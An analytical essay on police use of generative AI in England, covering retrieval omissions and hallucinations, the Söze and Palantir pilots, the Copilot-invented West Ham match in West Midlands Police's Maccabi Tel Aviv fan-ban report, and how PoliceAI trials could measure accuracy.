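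Suppose a detective asks who had the use of a white van in March, and the file contains 100,000 passages. In one, a neighbour says that "Danny had his uncle's Transit that weekend". The passage does not contain the words "white", "van" or "March", so the software might rank it 35th. If the model receives only the first 20, it will miss this passage and leave Danny out of its answer. The model might also write that the uncle reported the van stolen when nothing in the file supports this, an error often called a hallucination. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) explains that retrieval makes hallucinations less likely but does not prevent them, because the search can fail or the model can make mistakes while writing.

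Citations make an invented statement much easier to catch. The detective can open the uncle's interview, find no mention of a theft and delete the sentence. The detective does have to check that the cited document supports the sentence, since a model can cite a real document for a false claim. Citations do little to reveal a missed passage, because an answer with five sound citations looks the same whether the file contains five relevant passages or six.

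Checking a summary for false statements takes less work than checking it for omissions, as some invented numbers show. If a summary contains 50 statements and each independently has a 2% chance of being false, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. Checking them all against the cited documents at two minutes each takes 100 minutes. Suppose the file also has ten relevant passages and the software finds each of them 90% of the time. If the misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that it misses at least one. To be sure of finding a missed passage, the detective would have to read the rest of the file, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary. Asking the question in several ways and running a keyword search for "Transit" would help, but reading 1,000 passages at random would have only a 1% chance of finding Danny's.

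The missed passage could also be the one that clears a suspect. Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might help the defence, and police have to find it first. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists "disclosure assistants" among the first tools that PoliceAI, a new national centre, is meant to speed up. If the software overlooks an alibi in someone's text messages, the defence may never learn that the messages exist.

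Even when the tool makes no error, the wording of a search affects what it returns. A search for evidence that Danny was at the warehouse favours passages that seem to place him there, and a hospital record from the same evening may rank too low to reach the model. Calder and colleagues list 15 possible police tasks, including automatically collecting corroborating text from different witness statements. A detective who uses such a tool should also ask it for everything that contradicts the theory, because searching only for support automates confirmation bias.

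Restricting the sources removes some of the risk. The College of Policing is evaluating CoPA, an assistant that answers officers' questions about procedure using only nationally agreed guidance. That protects officers from unreliable websites, but the software can still miss the relevant paragraph.

### Söze and the 81 years of detective work

In 2024 Avon and Somerset Police tried Söze, an Australian program, on the evidence in 27 complex cases. Vaughan (2024), in *AI tool that can do '81 years of detective work'*, reported that the program can analyse video, financial transactions, social media, emails and other documents together. According to a widely repeated claim, Söze reviewed in 30 hours what would have taken a person 81 years.

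It is not clear who worked out the 81 years. Gavin Stephens, who chaired the National Police Chiefs' Council, told reporters, "I don't know how they came up with this estimate", where "they" could mean the force or the supplier. The quotation comes from a press report that a blog, The Coconut Whisperer (2024), reposted. The figure is exactly three years for each of the 27 cases. That may be a coincidence, but the estimate looks more like it was based on an assumption about a typical case than on a count of the documents.

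The 30-hour figure is also uncertain. Irish Legal News' *England* gives a time of just over six hours for "data structuring" and says the manual work would have taken 81 years "in theory". Both times could be right if the shorter one covers only organising the material, since putting messages in order by sender and date involves much less than reviewing evidence.

No force would have spent 81 years on these files, because detectives read only what looks promising, so the figure is not a saving. A fair comparison would be between the hours detectives normally spend on such a case and the hours they spend when using Söze, including time spent following up its leads. If each of the 27 cases produced 200 leads and each lead took an hour to check (both numbers are invented), checking them all would take 5,400 hours, or about three working years, compared with 30 hours of computer time.

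The published results are about speed. The Independent reported that police chiefs hoped the software could find new lines of inquiry in cold cases, but there seem to be no published figures on how much relevant evidence it missed or how many of its leads were false. The force could easily have measured some of this by running Söze on solved cases and counting how often it found the evidence that had solved them.

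Stephens was thinking of cold cases that look impossible because there is so much material. The standard can reasonably be lower for those cases. If a force has no staff to reopen a case, a program that finds half of the overlooked evidence is better than leaving the boxes in storage. In a current case with a suspect in custody, missing the other half could be disastrous.

### The Metropolitan Police's search for misconduct by officers

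The Metropolitan Police has used software to search its own records for officers who break the rules. In a pilot with the American company Palantir, it combined data that it already held and looked for patterns such as persistent absence, unusual overtime or repeated misuse of computer systems. In April 2026 it announced the results of a week's work:

| Suspected conduct | Officers | Status at the time |
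|---|---|---|
| Serious corruption and crime | 2 | Arrested |
| Serious corruption and crime | 2 | Suspended and under investigation for gross misconduct |
| Abuse of the system that rosters shifts | 98 | Under assessment for misconduct or gross misconduct |
| Abuse of the system that rosters shifts | About 500 | Sent prevention notices |
| Too little time in the office | 42 senior officers | Under assessment for misconduct |
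| Undeclared membership of the Freemasons | 12 | Under investigation for gross misconduct |
| Undeclared membership of the Freemasons | 30 | Sent prevention notices |

These add up to nearly 700 officers, if nobody appears twice. The software may not have flagged all of them, because the force credits the results to the pilot and other technology together, and shift records are unlikely to show membership of the Freemasons. The force has not said how many people the software flagged and staff then cleared, so nobody outside it can calculate an error rate. Press reports also differ on the number of arrests. LBC reported two, as the force did, while Hindustan Times reported three.

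Almost all of this was still unproven when the force announced it. An assessment comes before any finding, and the force described its suspicions about the 30 supposed Freemasons as uncorroborated. Its example of a useful pattern is an officer who is rarely at work and has declared a second job. That officer may be cheating the public, or may work part-time or be recovering from an operation. Other records or a conversation with a line manager would usually show which explanation is correct.

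A group representing frontline officers accused the Met of "Big Brother" tactics, according to The Justice Gap's *Met using Palantir AI to root out corrupt officers*. That objection is mainly about privacy and would apply even if every flag were correct. The force could help others judge the flags' accuracy by publishing how many of the 98 roster cases end in proven misconduct and how many of the 500 officers with notices had an innocent explanation.

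### West Midlands Police and the football game that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting supporters. Birmingham's safety advisory group, which the city council convenes to advise on large events, had decided to refuse them tickets, relying mainly on West Midlands Police. Two official accounts describe how the force reached its view: a letter to the Home Secretary from the chief inspector of constabulary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), and a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

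The force had good reason to worry about the game, because in early September it received reliable intelligence of local tension, including a call for people to "arm themselves". It still planned at first to let the visitors come. It changed its mind after looking into the serious violence around a game in Amsterdam in November 2024. On 1 October an officer discussed that violence with Dutch commanders by video. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer threw away his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email.

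A commander briefed the safety advisory group on 7 October, and Cooke found the briefing broadly accurate. The group's chair then asked for a clearer rationale. The force replied on 10 October with a letter that contained false or exaggerated statements about Amsterdam, and the committee understands that some of them came from an AI search. On 16 October the group decided against giving tickets to Maccabi's supporters.

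Ministers and others criticised the decision, and the group agreed to reassess the risk at a meeting on 24 October. The force wrote a much longer report for that meeting. In it, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent game in Britain had been against the London club West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such game had taken place.

The nonexistent game therefore cannot have caused the original ban, which came eight days before the meeting that considered the report. Later accounts often confuse this. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) wrongly describes the nonexistent game as one between Maccabi and Aston Villa. But the false statements in the letter of 10 October did come before the decision. The force did not repeat them in its oral briefing on 16 October, though Cooke thought they would have been in the commanders' minds.

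### How the force explained the error

Chief Constable Craig Guildford told the committee on 1 December that the West Ham game came from "social media scraping", and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and the mistake came from a Google search. But someone from the force had told Cooke's inspectors that the source was Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web, and called the error "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter on 12 January.

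The committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it. When he gave evidence on 6 January, he did not know that Copilot had been used, although others in the force did by then. But he had twice repeated an explanation without checking whether it was true, and the game had got into the report through the same failure to check. The use of Copilot also appears to have been unauthorised.

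### Confirmation bias and its consequences

Cooke listed several other errors in the report of 24 October. The table shows some of them alongside the facts and a place where the force could have checked each one.

| The force's statement | What Cooke found | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such game | West Ham or the Metropolitan Police |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch gave a figure of 1,200, and the force had itself recorded about 2,000 | The force's own records |
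| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw one Maccabi fan into a canal | Official Dutch reports |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver | Official Dutch reports |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | Official Dutch reports |

These mistakes all made the disorder, or the supporters' part in it, look worse. Random mistakes would presumably have made the supporters look less dangerous in a few places. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's recommendation and how strongly the force argued for it, and the committee agreed. The force also played down the threat to the supporters from people in Birmingham. When it recommended the ban, it had not yet consulted local Jewish representatives, so it had not heard from some of the people most likely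 to disagree. Neither inquiry found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the force.

Copilot's contribution is harder to establish. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam originated in a Copilot query, but did not identify them all. The figure of 5,000 officers looks like a human mistake. The Dutch police told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a game in Paris, and Guildford called the number a "professional assumption". Without Copilot, the report would not have contained its most embarrassing sentence, but it would probably still have been slanted.

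Automation bias may also have played a part, since somebody accepted Copilot's answer without checking it. Neither inquiry published that person's prompt or the full answer, so it is impossible to tell whether they trusted the software too much or just liked its answer.

Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told Parliament on 14 January that she no longer had confidence in Guildford (Al-Monitor, *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, 2026). Guildford then stepped down (Sky Sports, *Political pressure may have influenced decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). His temporary successor accepted Cooke's findings and reportedly suspended the use of Copilot, though the only source for the suspension is a news aggregator's summary (Particle.news, *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*).

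The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) announced in August that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a member of staff for possible gross misconduct, and two more officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the member of staff took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegations against Guildford and the officers include failing to check the briefing properly. The IOPC has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

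### Checks that would have caught the errors

Checking a list of West Ham's results would have shown in about a minute that the game never took place. One phone call to the Metropolitan Police would also have revealed the mistake, and a normal interest in the subject should have made West Midlands Police eager to call. If Maccabi's supporters had really been in London two years earlier, the Metropolitan Police would have had the best British evidence of how they behaved.

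The force also had an intelligence unit whose work includes validating this kind of material, but some of the material in the report had not gone through it. The commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. If the force had required a source beside every factual statement, somebody would have had to list Copilot as the source for the West Ham game, and readers would have known to check that claim first.

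A report can be slanted even when every sentence in it is true, so checking each fact would not have corrected the overall picture. Somebody also needed to look for evidence against the force's case. Maccabi had played elsewhere in Europe since the Amsterdam game, but the force seems to have spoken only to the Dutch police. Commanders in those places could have described how the supporters behaved and which policing had worked. If they had reported more violence, the force's case would have been stronger.

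The safety advisory group could also have asked harder questions. The committee noted that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record and criticised the group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence. The group's members may have assumed that senior officers had already checked the evidence. The most senior level of the force had approved the written report, but each approval was a useful check only if the approver was willing to ask where a statement came from.

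### PoliceAI's rules on generative AI

The government launched PoliceAI in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. Several forces had started using commercial AI tools for court statements before anyone had fully assessed them. In one of PoliceAI's first public acts, its head, Alex Murray, intervened to stop some of this use. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, which relays Financial Times reporting, quotes him as saying that such tools must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt".

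That is a standard for juries, and someone will have to turn it into a number. If a national system produced 500,000 statements a year and one in 1,000 contained an invented fact, it would put 500 invented facts into criminal cases each year, even though most people would call the tool very accurate.

The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announces the newest guidance, a roughly ten-minute online course on Copilot that the College developed with PoliceAI. Officers and staff must not use Copilot to create, review or edit material that forms part of the evidential process unless their force has specifically approved it. They may use it for administrative work, but they remain responsible for the content and must verify it by considering its source, sense and likely impact.

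The ban on evidential use would probably not have applied to the report on Maccabi's supporters, because the report was advice to a council body rather than evidence for a court. Only the general instruction to check would have covered it. Murray said every force already had a policy telling staff to check everything Copilot produces. That policy resembles the printed warnings on face-search results, which many American detectives ignored.

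An instruction to check AI output also does not protect anyone from an officer who wants a false document. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that Derbyshire Police is investigating an officer for allegedly using AI to create evidential material in several cases. According to the article, the officer allegedly told a chatbot to write case papers in a way that would influence charging decisions, and several rape convictions are under review. As of August, the officer had not been charged. If the allegation is true, a stored record of the officer's instructions to the chatbot would be the most useful safeguard, because a supervisor or defence lawyer could read it. Asking the chatbot afterwards how it reached its answer would not be an adequate substitute, since it may invent that explanation too.

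Witnesses also use these tools. A judge in Lewes halted a rape trial after learning that the complainant had used AI to prepare for court. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision and called on police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes criminal procedure rules to regulate such use, the Law Gazette reported. In October the IOPC warned police chiefs that if a force's AI policy was unclear, staff who were only trying to save time could commit misconduct without knowing it.

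### What the trials have measured

Hertfordshire Constabulary has tested a program called ADA that drafts witness statements from recorded video calls with victims of domestic abuse. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that ADA's statements were less readable than the average officer's and, in the first phase, included some invented content. Calder and colleagues point out that the evaluation did not compare statements based on the same interviews, so ADA's could have been harder to read because it was given longer or more confused accounts. A better test would give officers and the program the same recordings.

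Calder and colleagues explain that an invented detail in a statement might make a weak case look strong enough to charge. It might also ruin a strong case if the defence finds the detail and uses it to discredit an honest witness.

The usual proposed safeguard is for the officer to read the draft before anyone signs it. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for police chiefs in Massachusetts, warned in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* that officers may check the first few drafts carefully and then stop once the tool seems reliable. This is his opinion, but simple arithmetic supports it. If one draft in 50 contains an invented fact, about two-thirds of officers will find no invented facts in their first 20 drafts, however carefully they read, and will learn from experience that checking is a waste of time.

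None of these trials has shown how well a language model performs on live investigations. The published results for Söze do not compare its leads with those of detectives working on the same files, and the Hertfordshire evaluation assessed only drafting. Calder and colleagues found little research on language-model tools for policing. The Home Office plans pilots in up to ten forces during 2026–27, in which software will help officers to sort, summarise and disclose digital evidence. Before it had results from these pilots, it set a target of extending the tools to all forces in 2027.

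The pilots could still answer the main questions if PoliceAI designs them well. They should start with closed cases, because investigators already know which passages mattered. Some detectives would answer questions about a file with the software and others with an ordinary keyword search. Researchers would count the passages each group missed, the false statements it accepted and the hours it spent, including time for checking. Some questions should have no answer in the file, to test whether the model invents one. A handful of cases would be too few to estimate how often the software misses something.

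On live cases, where nobody knows the answer in advance, a second team could read a few randomly chosen files in full and compare its findings with the software's answers. That would be expensive, but it would also show whether detectives who relied on the software had stopped looking for what it missed.
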